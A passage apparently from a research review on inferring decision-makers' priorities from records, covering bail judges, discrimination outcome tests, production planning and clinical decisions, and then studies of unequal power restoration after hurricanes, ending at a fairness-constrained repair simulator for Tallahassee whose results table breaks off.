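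For every judge who failed, the largest violation was in the two lowest or two highest risk groups, and it usually involved Black defendants. No judge failed on the middle six groups alone. The judges underreacted to risk, treating predictably safe and predictably risky defendants too similarly.

An observer can learn more about a decision-maker's preferences from doubtful cases than from clear ones, though clear cases do expose mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who treats a patient for a heart attack if its probability is at least c. If c is 10%, the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer needs fewer decisions to estimate c if more patients have probabilities close to it. If the right treatment is always obvious, any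 value of c would lead to the same decisions, so a longer record doesn't help.

The New York test can rule out unrecorded signs of risk, and any preference that depends only on the listed features, as explanations for a judge's decisions. It is fairly safe from artefacts, because the software only sorts the cases and the comparison uses actual court attendance. Poor sorting would tend to hide mistakes rather than create them. But the test can't rule out preferences about unlisted features. If a judge is reluctant to detain people with certain family circumstances, and those people miss court more often, the judge's leniency will look like a mistake. Following an institutional rule that ties release to an unlisted feature could also look like a mistake.

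The test can also miss a false belief about a whole group. When it allows a judge's preferences to depend on race, it compares Black defendants only with one another. A judge who overestimates the risk of all Black defendants to the same degree therefore passes, because that judge behaves like one who applies a stricter standard to them. The dispatchers who think every repair in district B takes two hours would pass a similar test if the utility function let their preferences depend on the district.

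A model that perfectly predicted these judges' future decisions would also predict their mistakes, so it would not reveal their priorities. Rambachan also estimates what would happen if a statistical rule replaced the judges who failed, using a worst-case measure that combines missed court dates with detentions. When the rule decided only the cases with very low or very high predicted risk, the results were at least as good as the judges' and up to 20% better. When it decided every case, they could be up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight missed court dates received relative to detentions. An engineer who wants to correct a human record might therefore start with the cases where mistakes are clearest and leave the rest to people.

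### Success rates and double standards

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler check for discrimination, now known as the outcome test. The analyst compares how often approved borrowers from each group repay, rather than how often the lender approves each group. If borrowers from one group repay more often, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard. With police searches, the analyst compares how often officers find contraband. If they found it in 40% of searches of one group and 25% of searches of another, the test would suggest that they searched the second group on weaker suspicion. The analyst needs no record of what the officers noticed, because the success rate already reflects it.

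But the outcome test compares averages, while a double standard concerns people at the margin, whom the officer only just decided to search. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine white drivers who have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers who have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, regardless of race. They find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the Black drivers, so the outcome test suggests prejudice against Black drivers where there is none. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because the averages depend mostly on people far from the margin.

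Comparing search rates as well does not always help. In another of their examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those, while for blue drivers the figures are 64% and 44%. Both comparisons suggest prejudice against red drivers, and the figures fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue ones. But they fit equally well with 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue ones, which would be prejudice against blue drivers, provided that officers can more easily tell guilty from innocent among blue drivers. Both accounts predict the same future search and success rates, so accurate predictions wouldn't show which thresholds the officers use.

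Simoiu and colleagues therefore jointly estimate the thresholds and the spread of risk in each group. To get a single answer, they assume that risk follows a particular family of curves, and that race and police department affect each curve separately. Using data on 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, they found that the outcome test could mislead in practice as well as in theory.

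Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that such estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model. They instead infer discrimination against a group only if its members are approved for loans less often and those who are approved repay more often. If a lender holds everyone to one standard, a generally more creditworthy group will be approved more often and a generally less creditworthy group will repay less often, so neither will meet both conditions.

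This reasoning assumes that as risk increases, a group's share of the people at each level of risk either rises steadily or falls steadily. The assumption fails for the red and blue drivers, because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out. Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law school, bail and policing, although they had to estimate risk from incomplete records. They then applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California, and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

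Even a correct result of this kind shows only that the standards differ, not why. Officers may dislike a group, overestimate how many of its members carry contraband, or follow a departmental rule that sets a lower threshold for searching them. The outcome test can also miss favouritism between options with equal results. In the two-district example, every first repair restores 100 homes, so the success rates are equal even if the crew always starts in A.

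### Weights on competing objectives

Judges and police officers in these studies choose between two actions, whereas a factory planner chooses among a vast number of schedules and has to balance several goals. Inverse optimisation estimates how much weight the planner gives each goal. The analyst lists candidate objectives and the known constraints, then finds the weights that bring the recorded plans closest to being the best available.

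Suppose that a dispatcher's plan takes four hours of overtime and leaves one job late, when another possible plan took one hour and left three jobs late. The dispatcher accepted three extra hours to avoid two late jobs, so a late job must matter at least 1.5 times as much as an hour of overtime. More plans narrow the range. If no weights make every plan the best one, the analyst solves

minimise Σ εᵢ + λ‖c‖₁, subject to cᵀxᵢ − cᵀx̃ ≤ εᵢ for every recorded plan xᵢ and every feasible alternative x̃.

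The vector c contains the weights, and εᵢ is the amount by which plan i falls short of the best alternative. The λ term favours weights of zero, which keeps the explanation simple. There are far too many alternatives to list, so the algorithm picks some weights, searches for schedules that beat the recorded ones under those weights, adds those schedules to the alternatives it compares against, and repeats.

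*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a Dow chemical plant. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order, and planners decide how long to make each one before switching to the next. The data were 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. Several planners wrote the plans, but the researchers treated them as one person's work. The researchers based seven candidate objectives on an interview with a planner, and later asked an expert planner about the results.

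| Candidate objective | Recovered weight | Expert planner's view |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of holding stock | Zero | Right: planners never calculate this cost |
| No shortage at the start of a production run | High | Too low compared with the end of a run |
| No shortage at the end of a run | Higher than at the start | Too high compared with the start |
| No excess at the start of a run | Much lower than for shortages | Right: shortages are worse |
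| No excess at the end of a run | Much lower than for shortages | Right: shortages are worse |
| Production cycles of consistent length | Fairly high | Right |
| No gaps in production | Fairly high, but below shortages | Too low: planners almost never idle the plant deliberately |

The researchers estimated the weights from 50 plans and predicted the other 20, repeating this with five random splits. A model that included only the cost of holding stock predicted stock levels far below the real ones. Adding the four objectives about shortages and excesses improved the predictions, and including all seven objectives improved them again. Predictions were best when the weights could also vary by product and by how far ahead the planner was looking.

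Dixit and colleagues turned the weights into 11 statements about how planners think, and the expert confirmed nine. The expert rejected the statements about the relative importance of the start and end of a run and about the trade-off between gaps and stock levels. The model with seven fixed weights predicted better than the simpler models but got these two priorities wrong. When the weights could vary over time, shortages at the start of a run became more important than those at the end, and the expert agreed with this version.

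The error about gaps probably came from unrecorded information. The plans contain a few short gaps, and nobody knows why. A model fitted to those plans cannot penalize gaps as heavily as the planners think they deserve.

The interview is useful evidence because it doesn't come from the plans, but it involved only one expert, and some of the statements, such as that shortages are worse than surpluses, would be true at most factories. The expert agreed that some products matter more than others, but the researchers never learned whether the particular weights were right. As they point out, a heavy penalty on running short of a product could mean that its demand forecasts are consistently too low, so we can't tell from the weights alone whether planners preferred that product or were responding to bad forecasts.

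Recovered priorities also don't always show whether people were following a preference or a rule. At Dow, a higher level of planning sets the target for cycle length, so the planners may keep to it because they have to. The elimination of the cost of holding stock may be partly an artefact of the term that favours zero weights, although the expert independently confirmed that result.

If a utility copied this approach, its results would also depend on who listed the objectives. Dispatchers interviewed for the list would probably mention hospitals, the number of homes and travel time. They are less likely to volunteer that they favour district A, and an objective that isn't on the list can't receive a weight. The utility would therefore have to add district to the list, even if every dispatcher denied that it mattered.

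Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, add rules to the list. They write each candidate rule as a logical statement, such as "use unit B only if unit A is producing at least a certain amount", and estimate a reward for following it. The planner can break a rule if the other benefits are large enough. In all three of their case studies, including one on Amazon's delivery routes, modelling rules and preferences together gave better predictions. If the utility's log included the number of telephone reports, this method could compare "follow the reports" with "A first", but it would not show whether the dispatchers agreed with the rule.

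### Doctors' beliefs under a fixed objective

The usual inverse methods assume competence and infer what people want. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) instead let the analyst specify what people should want. Their method then infers how people's decisions fall short of it by estimating how reliably they choose the better action, how much they overrate the information they get from tests, and how readily they change their minds.

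In a simulation, a doctor can order tests that are right 70% of the time, losing 1 point for each, or stop and give a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. Half of the patients are ill. After two positive tests, the chance that the patient is healthy is still 16%. After three it is 7%, so an unbiased doctor waits for the third. One simulated doctor overrated the tests and another read them correctly but settled for less evidence, and both stopped after two positive tests.

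Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning attributed both doctors' decisions to low concern about mistakes. It estimated that they gave a wrong diagnosis 2.7 and 2.6 times as much weight as a correct one, with margins of about 0.3, when the true ratio was 3.6. Because the doctors behaved so similarly, predicting their decisions well would not have exposed the error. With the reward fixed at its true value, the new method could tell the two biases apart.

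Jarrett and colleagues then studied clinicians' decisions about whether to order a brain scan, using six-monthly records of 1,737 patients from a research project on Alzheimer's disease. They deducted 1 point for each scan and gave 2.5 points for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition. On their scale for optimism about scans, where zero is neutral, clinicians scored 0.26 for patients as a whole, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for those with a genetic risk factor. The researchers note that this caution fits what is known medically about who is at higher risk.

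They call the result an "as-if" interpretation, not a description of what happens in a clinician's head. That is appropriate because the analyst must fix the preferences before the method attributes differences to beliefs. If clinicians value a scan more for some patients than for others, the difference will look like optimism. Unrecorded information could have the same effect, since the model reduces each visit to one of 12 combinations of test results. So could an institution's rule, since a research project may schedule scans in advance.

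A utility could use the method with a reward it is willing to defend, such as equal value for every home. If dispatchers unjustly preferred A, the method would then tend to attribute their choices to misjudging repairs in B. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes the opposite error, treating misjudgment as preference.

### Priorities that change

Most of these methods also assume that people's priorities and beliefs stay the same throughout the record. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) drops this assumption for decisions about which patients receive donated livers. It treats clinicians as learners who revise their beliefs after each transplant. The log contains the patients, organs and choices, but not how the clinicians judged the results, so the method must infer both the benefit they saw in each choice and how their beliefs developed. One version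 assumes that clinicians update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and a more flexible version assumes only that their behaviour changes gradually.

The estimates can be used to check whether a new guideline has worked. If the guideline replaces an old measurement with two new ones, the estimates should show whether each new measurement gained importance after the guideline appeared. A pattern that changes on the date of a new rule is unlikely to be a personal preference, so the timing is some evidence that clinicians are following the rule. But clinicians can also change their practice without any rule. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022), which examines decisions to accept or refuse a donated liver, describes how clinicians became less willing to rely on a single score.

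The utility's log covers years of storms, so it may contain similar changes. If dispatchers always chose A in the first 600 storms and chose it in half of the last 400, A would still make up 80% of the logged choices. An analyst who estimated one set of weights for the whole period would report a preference that dispatchers no longer have.

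## Unequal power restoration after storms

Records of bail decisions and production plans show what people chose, but electric utilities rarely share comparable records of storm repairs, so most researchers have had to rely on outage durations. Many find a restoration disparity, in which some communities, usually poorer or minority ones, wait longer for power than others after comparable damage. A dispatch system trained on a utility's log could reproduce this disparity, but the disparity might be caused by a dispatcher's preference, a general rule about which repairs come first, or weak lines that take longer to fix.

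### Which repairs come first

American utilities repair the grid in roughly the same order after every storm. According to the Department of Energy's *Restoring Power After a Storm* (2018), they start with power plants, high-voltage transmission lines and substations, then restore essential services such as hospitals, nursing homes, police stations and water systems. Crews next repair the lines that will return power to the most customers in the least time, and leave individual homes and small groups of customers until last. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, describes the final steps in the same words. Commercial and industrial firms usually come after critical facilities and before households, according to *Socioeconomic vulnerability and differential impact of severe weather-induced power outages* (Ganz, Duan and Ji, 2023).

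The list doesn't mention income or race, and it leaves some choices open, such as which of two equally large lines to repair first. *Service Restoration Process*, the version from the utility FirstEnergy, warns that the order may change with conditions.

Poorer places can still end up waiting longer because, according to Ganz and colleagues, they tend to be further from commercial and industrial centres and have often received less investment in infrastructure. Suppose a storm cuts power to 100 homes in each of two districts. The homes in district A are all on one damaged line, while those in district B are split evenly between two. Each repair takes the crew an hour. If the crew starts in A, the homes there wait one hour and those in B wait two or three, for a total of 350 home-hours without power. The total rises to 400 if the crew repairs A second and 450 if last. A dispatcher who wants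 to restore the most customers in the least time will therefore start in A, leaving homes in B to wait 2.5 hours on average.

The people in B wait because of how the utility laid out its lines, not because of any opinion this dispatcher has about them. Whether their wait counts as a restoration disparity depends on what "comparable damage" means. The districts have the same number of homes without power, but B has twice as many faults. Researchers usually know how many customers lost power but not how many faults caused the outages.

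### Poverty and outage length in 588 counties

Ganz and colleagues studied eight hurricanes that struck the south-eastern United States between 2017 and 2020, using data on 588 counties and more than 15 million customers who lost power. In each county, they measured the time from the peak of the outage until fewer than 5% of customers were without power. They ranked the counties by the federal Social Vulnerability Index, which has separate parts for socioeconomic status, household characteristics, racial and ethnic minority status, and housing and transport.

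The simplest comparison shows a wide gap. When about 3,000 customers lost power, the outage lasted around 338 minutes in counties with below-average socioeconomic vulnerability and 1,269 minutes in the others. Some of this difference could come from the storms, since poorer counties may have had stronger winds, and neighbouring counties tend to resemble one another. The researchers therefore fitted a model of the form

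log(duration) = ρ × (neighbours' log durations) + β × (county's features) + θ × (neighbours' features) + storm and state effects + error.

The features include the four parts of the index, the peak number of customers without power, population, area, wind speed and flood risk. After accounting for effects between neighbouring counties, moving from the bottom to the top of the socioeconomic scale raised the logarithm of duration by 0.589. Moving up one decile, a tenth of the scale, therefore made outages 6.1% longer (e^0.0589 − 1), or about 170 minutes on average.

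The estimate stayed positive when the researchers included only counties with winds of at least tropical-storm strength. It was also positive for seven of the eight hurricanes when each was analyzed separately, but only two of those seven estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, because one storm provides little data. The estimate was about 0.65 for the six hurricanes that came ashore on the Gulf coast and 0.02 for the two on the Atlantic coast, although this difference could be due to chance. A separate study of Gulf Coast counties from 2017 to 2022, described by Ohio State University, also found longer outages where socioeconomic vulnerability was high.

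Ganz and colleagues found no significant link between outage length and the minority-status part of the index, even when it was the only part in the model. In the main model, before accounting for spillovers between counties, the margin of error runs from outages about 5% shorter per decile to about 2% longer. That range excludes an effect as large as the one for socioeconomic vulnerability, but not a smaller one. Among counties with strong winds, those with higher minority-status scores had significantly shorter outages. The researchers caution that their results on race are imprecise and are not good evidence that race makes no difference. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites another county-level analysis, covering heat waves and floods as well as hurricanes, in which the counties with the highest racial and ethnic vulnerability had the longest outages.

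### Results from smaller areas

Lim, Román-Palacios and colleagues (2026), in *Hurricane power outage burden lands unequally*, measured outages from space by comparing night-time light before and after 30 hurricanes between 2012 and 2024. They had 156,032 observations, one for each census tract (usually a few thousand residents) in each storm. They counted a tract as having lost power if its light was still at least slightly below normal about three days after landfall, which was true of 32% of the observations.

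A tract 10 percentile points higher on the minority-status scale was 3.47 percentage points more likely to have lost power. Differences in recovery were smaller. Recovery, measured as the share of lost light that had returned after 30 days, averaged 77%. It was 0.48 percentage points lower in tracts 10 points higher on the minority-status scale, which could be chance (p = 0.12). For the same increase on the housing and transport scale, which covers mobile homes, crowding and households without a car, recovery was 0.42 points lower, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). Tracts at the 75th percentile of that scale recovered only about two points less of their lost light than tracts at the 25th.

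Lim and colleagues conclude that disparities appear before restoration begins. But crews have usually been working for some time by the third day, and a tract that regained power within a day would count as never having lost it. Part of the measured disparity in who lost power may therefore come from differences in how quickly it was restored.

The preprint *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice* puts more emphasis on restoration. It analyzes daily outage data by zip code from California, Texas and Georgia over 18 months. Densely populated places generally had shorter interruptions, as expected from the repair order. But Black, Hispanic and low-income communities had more severe outages than white and high-income communities of similar density, and further tests showed slower restoration in minority communities. The researchers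 found little evidence that exposure to hazards or past underinvestment explained the difference. Lim and colleagues, apparently referring to the same study, object that it could not separate the effects of fragile infrastructure from those of low restoration priority.

After Hurricane Ida struck Louisiana in 2021, Coleman, Esmalian and colleagues collected outage figures by zip code from the power company's website (*Energy Inequality in Climate Hazards*, 2022). Away from the coast, the median recovery took one day longer in lower-income zip codes and two days longer in those with a larger Black population. On the coast, recovery took one day longer in zip codes with a larger Black population.

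Other studies found little or no disadvantage. *Unequal resilience* (Liévanos and Horne, 2017) used one utility's outage database for 2002 to 2004 to compare census block groups, which are smaller than tracts. A measure of American Indian disadvantage was correlated with outage duration. But in models that allowed for the similarity of neighbouring areas, nearness to hospitals, the number of customers each fault affected, and the season explained duration most consistently.

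*Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state* (Richards, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) found no significant link between outage duration and either poverty or limited English. Outages seemed longer where more than 23% of adults had a disability, but the disability measure as a whole was not statistically significant, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers added utilities with less reliable data. *Power Outages and Social Vulnerability* (Kagiliery, 2026), a master's project at Duke University, even found that race and income indicators were associated with shorter outages in North Carolina, though Kagiliery notes that the data's resolution was a limitation.

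| Study | Areas compared | Outages covered | Result for length of outage or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | 588 south-eastern counties | 8 hurricanes | 6.1% longer per decile of socioeconomic vulnerability; no clear link with minority status |
| Lim and colleagues | Census tracts in 18 states | 30 hurricanes | Slower recovery with housing and transport vulnerability; weaker evidence for minority status |
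| *High-resolution analysis of power outages and extreme weather events exposes environmental injustice* | Zip codes in three states | All outages over 18 months | Slower restoration in minority communities |
| Coleman and colleagues | Louisiana zip codes | Hurricane Ida | One or two days longer in lower-income or Black areas |
| Liévanos and Horne | Block groups, one utility | Outages in 2002–2004 | Hospitals, customers per fault and season explain most consistently |
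| Richards and colleagues | 23 areas of Washington State, each one utility's customers in one county | Outages in 2018–2021 | No significant link with poverty or limited English |
| Kagiliery | North Carolina, with census-tract data | Average outage duration | Race and income indicators linked to shorter outages |

### Why the results differ

Zip-code studies may find racial gaps that the county study missed partly because they compare smaller areas. Suppose two counties each have a rich half where power returns in one day and a poor half where it takes three. Both counties would have the same average outage and the same vulnerability score, so comparing them would not reveal the gap within each. Because Ganz and colleagues used a 5% cut-off, a neighbourhood with 4% of a county's customers could also wait another week without changing the county's figure. County figures could hide racial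 gaps in these ways if minority residents live in particular neighbourhoods of otherwise mixed counties.

County data can also misstate the number of electricity customers. Richards and colleagues checked a common method of estimating this number from census figures. For Ferry County, it gave 3,526 customers, while data from the utilities gave 5,153. An outage affecting 200 customers would therefore exceed a 5% cut-off with the census estimate but not with the utility data. The method tended to underestimate the number of customers in smaller counties, so the errors would not simply cancel out.

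Satellites measure lost light, not how many homes lost power. If a bright shopping district and a dim suburb both lose all their power, the district loses far more light, although the homes in both are equally dark. Lim and colleagues found that minority tracts lost more light, but the difference almost vanished when they divided each tract's loss by its normal brightness. A wealthy street running on generators can also look as if its power is back.

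The 30-day measure of recovery is also too coarse to detect short delays, since an area counts as recovered whether its light returns on the fifth day or the twenty-ninth. The satellite study could therefore miss the delays of a few hours that Ganz and colleagues found, so its weak results on recovery don't contradict theirs.

Researchers also disagree about which differences between places to adjust for. In the satellite data, adjusting for tree cover and paved or built-up land shrank the minority gap in who lost power from 3.50 to 0.70 percentage points, and the gap in lost light to about zero. Trees bring down lines, and a dense city centre may have more backup connections, so comparing places with similar land cover seems reasonable. But past segregation may have affected where a city planted trees and where the utility built backup lines. Lim and colleagues accept that their data cannot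 show whether land cover is a separate cause of outages or one of the ways past inequality leads to them.

The same question about density applies to the two lines in B. To test whether a dispatcher treats equal jobs equally, an analyst should compare lines that serve the same number of homes. But if the utility gave B smaller and more exposed lines because its residents were poor, this comparison removes part of the inequality the analyst may want to measure. The preprint on three states found a gap between places of similar density, which suggests that density does not fully explain the gap there. Liévanos and Horne had better information on density because they knew how many customers each fault affected.

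Comparing only places that lost power can mislead in another way. Suppose that strong and mild storms are equally common. District A has sturdy lines and loses power only in strong storms, for 10 hours each time. District B loses power in both, for 12 hours after a strong storm and 4 hours after a mild one. B's average outage is 8 hours and A's is 10, even though power takes longer to return in B after strong storms. Statisticians call this collider bias, and Lim and colleagues warn that it may affect their results on recovery. A precise measure of storm strength would solve the problem, but wind speed at the centre of a tract only roughly indicates what hit its power lines.

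Ganz and colleagues also included only counties that lost power, and their main model covered only outages longer than an hour. When they lowered that minimum to five minutes, which added 242 observations to the original 862, the coefficient on socioeconomic vulnerability rose from 0.614 to 0.684. Leaving out brief outages therefore doesn't seem to have produced their result.

Some of the disagreement between the studies may reflect real differences. The Washington study covers every kind of outage, and half of the interruptions lasted 90 minutes or less. On an ordinary day, few outages are probably waiting for a crew, so the order of repairs matters less than after a hurricane. The North Carolina result is less of an outlier than it seems. Ganz and colleagues' data on Hurricane Isaias all came from that state, and Isaias was the only one of their eight storms in which poorer counties appeared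 to have shorter outages, although the estimate was too imprecise to mean much by itself.

The evidence that poorer places wait longer for power is strongest for hurricanes on the Gulf coast, though some also comes from single cities. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.61 between a region's income and its outage duration in Tallahassee. Findings on race depend more on the size of the areas studied and which factors the studies adjust for. None of these results identifies the cause of the longer waits.

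### Decision rules or institutional bias

Political scientists have long argued about why cities serve some neighbourhoods better than others. Lineberry (1988) recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s researchers were sure that city governments discriminated against minorities and the poor. Lineberry's own 1977 study of San Antonio found that class, race and political power were poor predictors of which areas had better services. The age of a neighbourhood and city departments' working rules explained more. For example, a police department that tried to give every officer an equal workload might assign more officers to some areas than others. Boyle and Jacobs (1982) write in *The Intracity Distribution of Services* that most earlier researchers had reached a similar conclusion and called the result "unpatterned inequality".

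Liévanos and Horne tested both explanations on power outages. If the utility is biased as an institution, disadvantaged groups should wait longer even when the repair rules don't account for the delay. If general rules explain the differences, outage duration should depend on factors in those rules, such as hospitals and the number of customers. Their results mostly supported the second explanation.

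However, the criteria in these rules partly reflect earlier decisions, such as where to build the hospital and how many homes to connect to each line. If those decisions favoured richer areas, a dispatcher who follows the rules exactly will continue to favour them. Tormos-Aponte, García-López and Painter (2021), in *Energy inequality and clientelism in the wake of disasters*, call the usual repair order "colorblind restoration" and argue that it places a larger burden on marginalised communities because it ignores existing inequalities. Their summary for a general audience, Good Authority's *Hurricanes may not discriminate, but governments and utility companies do*, adds that this can happen without anyone intending it.

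Both sides could therefore agree that the rules cause the delay and still disagree about whether to call it bias. The preprint on three states suggests that some delay remains even among places that the rules treat as equal, at least when those places have similar density. When Lim and colleagues compared tracts served by the same utility in the same hurricane, the minority gap in who lost power was 3.39 percentage points, almost as large as before. Differences between utility companies therefore don't explain much of that gap. But one company may have older poles in one neighbourhood than in another, and its crews may take longer to repair them.

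Planned blackouts may be a better test of priorities, because the operator decides which areas to switch off. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, demand for electricity in Texas exceeded supply, so operators cut power to some areas to save the rest of the grid. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2021), in *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm*, tried to get detailed outage records for Harris County, which includes Houston, from the company that owned the lines. They couldn't, so they used mobile phone activity instead, since people without electricity can't charge their phones and may leave home. Low-income and minority areas appeared to have more extensive and longer outages, and the researchers inferred that the company had managed the cuts unequally.

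That inference may be premature. Coleman and colleagues note in their study of the same storm that operators try to avoid cutting power to hospitals and other critical facilities. Homes on the same lines keep their power too. If richer areas have more such lines, a rule to protect hospitals would produce the same pattern as a preference for richer customers. Some people may also have left home for reasons other than a power cut, such as burst pipes, which were more severe for low-income and minority groups.

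### Where crews went in Puerto Rico

Hurricane María cut off power to all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and full restoration took more than 425 days. The public utility, PREPA, recorded every crew it sent out, and Tormos-Aponte and colleagues obtained these records under the island's open government data rules. They could identify the date and place of 18,614 deployments. The median deployment came 78 days after landfall.

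For each deployment, they modelled the number of days since landfall using the area's social vulnerability, the party that won it in the 2016 governor's election, nearby hospitals, its share of urban land, and other features.

| Difference between areas | Estimated change in days until a crew |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban instead of entirely rural | About 30 fewer |
| Within two miles of a hospital | About 8 fewer |
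| Won by the governor's party | About 2.5 fewer |
| Highest instead of lowest socioeconomic vulnerability | About 8 more |
| Highest instead of lowest minority-status score | About 9 more |

The two largest reductions match the official priorities. In interviews, PREPA officials said they followed the standard repair order and also prioritized pharmaceutical factories and large commercial properties. But the model showed no effect for factories, hotels or shopping malls. Areas that had supported the governor did benefit, although no official list gives them priority.

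Politicians could influence the utility, PREPA, because the ruling party appoints its executives, and the governor removed executives three times during the recovery. The data cover 18,614 crew deployments, but the researchers recorded election results only for whole municipalities, of which there are 78, so the effect of party is much less certain than the number of deployments might suggest. *Clientelism and Corruption in the Wake of Disasters*, by Tormos-Aponte, Prudencio and colleagues, also uses crew deployments and election results, and treats disaster aid given for electoral reasons as a form of corruption.

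The expected wait for a crew is only about 9% longer at the top of the socioeconomic vulnerability scale than at the bottom. In the hurricanes that Ganz and colleagues studied, outages were about 80% longer at the top of a similar scale than at the bottom. The places and indexes differ too much for an exact comparison, but the difference suggests that long outages can have causes other than a late crew.

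Tormos-Aponte and colleagues also report that overall vulnerability adds more than 17 days, but this figure is hard to interpret because their model includes both the overall index and the four parts from which they built it. Overall vulnerability can hardly rise while all its parts stay the same. The article is also inconsistent about which end of the scale means more vulnerable, although its conclusions match the codebook, where 1 is the worst score. Tormos-Aponte, García-López and Painter (2022) later published a *Corrigendum to "Energy inequality and clientelism in the wake of disasters"*, and anyone who reuses the figures should check them against it.

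The larger difficulty is that the researchers probably measured damage too crudely. They used flooding and wind speed to represent it, and neither clearly predicted when crews arrived, though it would be surprising if damage had made no difference. If lines in poorer areas were older and more of them fell, the delays from the extra work could look like neglect in the model's results. The researchers also counted the days to every deployment, not just the first one to each place, so a neighbourhood that needed ten visits would have a late average even if the first crew arrived early.

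The record also doesn't show why a crew went where it did. A dispatcher might have preferred one neighbourhood, an executive might have given an order, or a blocked road or an outage on the transmission line feeding the area might have delayed the crew. Tormos-Aponte and colleagues interpret their results as evidence about how the government responded, which the data support better than a claim about individual dispatchers.

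### Data that would show dispatchers' priorities

The length of an outage combines several delays:

duration = time until someone reports it + wait for a crew + travel time + repair time.

The dispatcher's ranking mainly affects the wait for a crew. Suppose districts A and B each have an outage that lasts six hours after the first report, and travel takes almost no time. In A the crew arrives after one hour and works for five, while in B it arrives after five hours and works for one. The outages last equally long even though the dispatcher put A well ahead. If crews instead reach both districts after one hour but need five hours for repairs in A and eight in B, B has the longer outage even though the dispatcher treated the districts alike.

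Oracle's format for outage records already has fields for the crew times needed to separate these delays. Ji and Ganz write in *Power outages leave poor communities in the dark longer* (The Conversation) that power companies also hold detailed data on electricity use and grid performance. But even precise records of waiting times don't show what else the dispatcher could have done. For example, a crew that reached B after five hours might have spent the first four at a hospital.

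To identify priorities, researchers would need to know, for every assignment:

- which other jobs were open at that moment
- how many customers and critical facilities each job affected
- how long the dispatcher expected each repair to take
- which crews were free, where they were and what they could repair
- whether the lines feeding each area were working
- who made the choice, and whether anyone changed it later

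They could then find pairs of jobs from different districts that were alike in everything the repair rules mention. If a dispatcher had no preference, there would be about a 95% chance that the richer district came first in 40 to 60 of 100 such pairs. A result of 55 could therefore easily be chance, but 80 would be hard to explain that way. They could use the expected repair times to check whether a mistaken belief about repairs in B could explain a result like 80.

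None of these studies has such data. The Puerto Rico records come closest, since they show when and where PREPA sent its crews, but they don't show which jobs were waiting at the time. Liévanos and Horne used a utility's database, but they analysed how long outages lasted, not the order in which dispatchers assigned crews. The evidence can therefore establish that some communities wait longer, but not that any dispatcher wanted them to. Utilities may not have the full record either, since some, like Nashville's, have assigned part of the work on paper.

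## Repair policies learned from records, and ways to correct them

Tallahassee, Florida, has shared more about its repairs than most utilities do. *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* uses the city's 2018 household records of repair requests and electricity use. Hurricane Michael caused widespread outages in the city that October. The researchers also interviewed officials about how the city decided where to send crews, which can't be determined from outage durations alone.

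### Repairs by number of requests

Officials in Tallahassee explained that after a hurricane they struggle to tell in real time which areas have lost power, so the city often prioritizes repairs by the number of requests from each region. This practice closely resembles the telephone rule in the two-district example. Regions with ten or fewer requests had outages 34.19% longer than the rest. The researchers think people in disadvantaged areas send fewer requests because they know less about how to report an outage, which would help explain the correlation of −0.61 between income and outage duration.

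The 34% difference probably has more than one cause, though. A region may send few requests because few of its customers lost power, and utilities normally leave small outages until last. To isolate the effect of under-reporting, the researchers would have to compare regions where equal numbers of homes lost power, which the electricity-use records might allow.

### One repair team and 55 regions

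The researchers tested other repair orders in a simulator, where one team travels between 55 regions (census tracts). A region's outage time is the sum of the repair times for that region and every region before it, plus travel time. The simulator draws repair times from the city's records, and a run ends when every region has power.

A planner has to forecast repair times, which can put regions with less predictable times at a disadvantage. Suppose that a repair takes three hours on average in both region A and region B, but between two and four hours in A and between one and five in B. If a planner uses the longest times and starts in A, the forecast wait is four hours for A and nine for B, a total of 13. If it starts in B, the forecast wait is five hours for B and nine for A, a total of 14. It therefore starts in A, although the average repair times are equal.

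The new method forecasts ranges that should contain 90% of repair times and checks them against records that were set aside. If the forecast was two to six hours and the repair took seven, the range missed by one hour. The method uses these misses to adjust the ranges, with separate margins for low-, middle- and high-income regions. The usual technique pools the misses from all regions and adjusts every range by one margin, which may be too small for low-income regions. With the new method, more of the repair times in low-income regions fell within their ranges, even though the ranges were 11–15% shorter than with two older techniques. Covering more cases usually requires longer ranges, so the underlying forecasts may also have improved.

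A reinforcement learner then uses these ranges to choose which region to repair next. It solves

minimise the average outage, subject to W(j, k) ≤ 8 for every pair of income groups j and k.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the outage durations of two groups. In its simplest form, when both groups have the same number of outages, W is calculated by sorting each group's outages by duration, pairing them in order, and averaging the differences. The inequity score is the largest W between any two groups. During training, a penalty on inequity grows while the score is above 8 and shrinks while it is below.

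The table shows averages from ten experiments.

| Order of repairs | Average outage (hours) | Inequity score |
|---|---|---|
| City's actual order | 57.5 | 17.3 |
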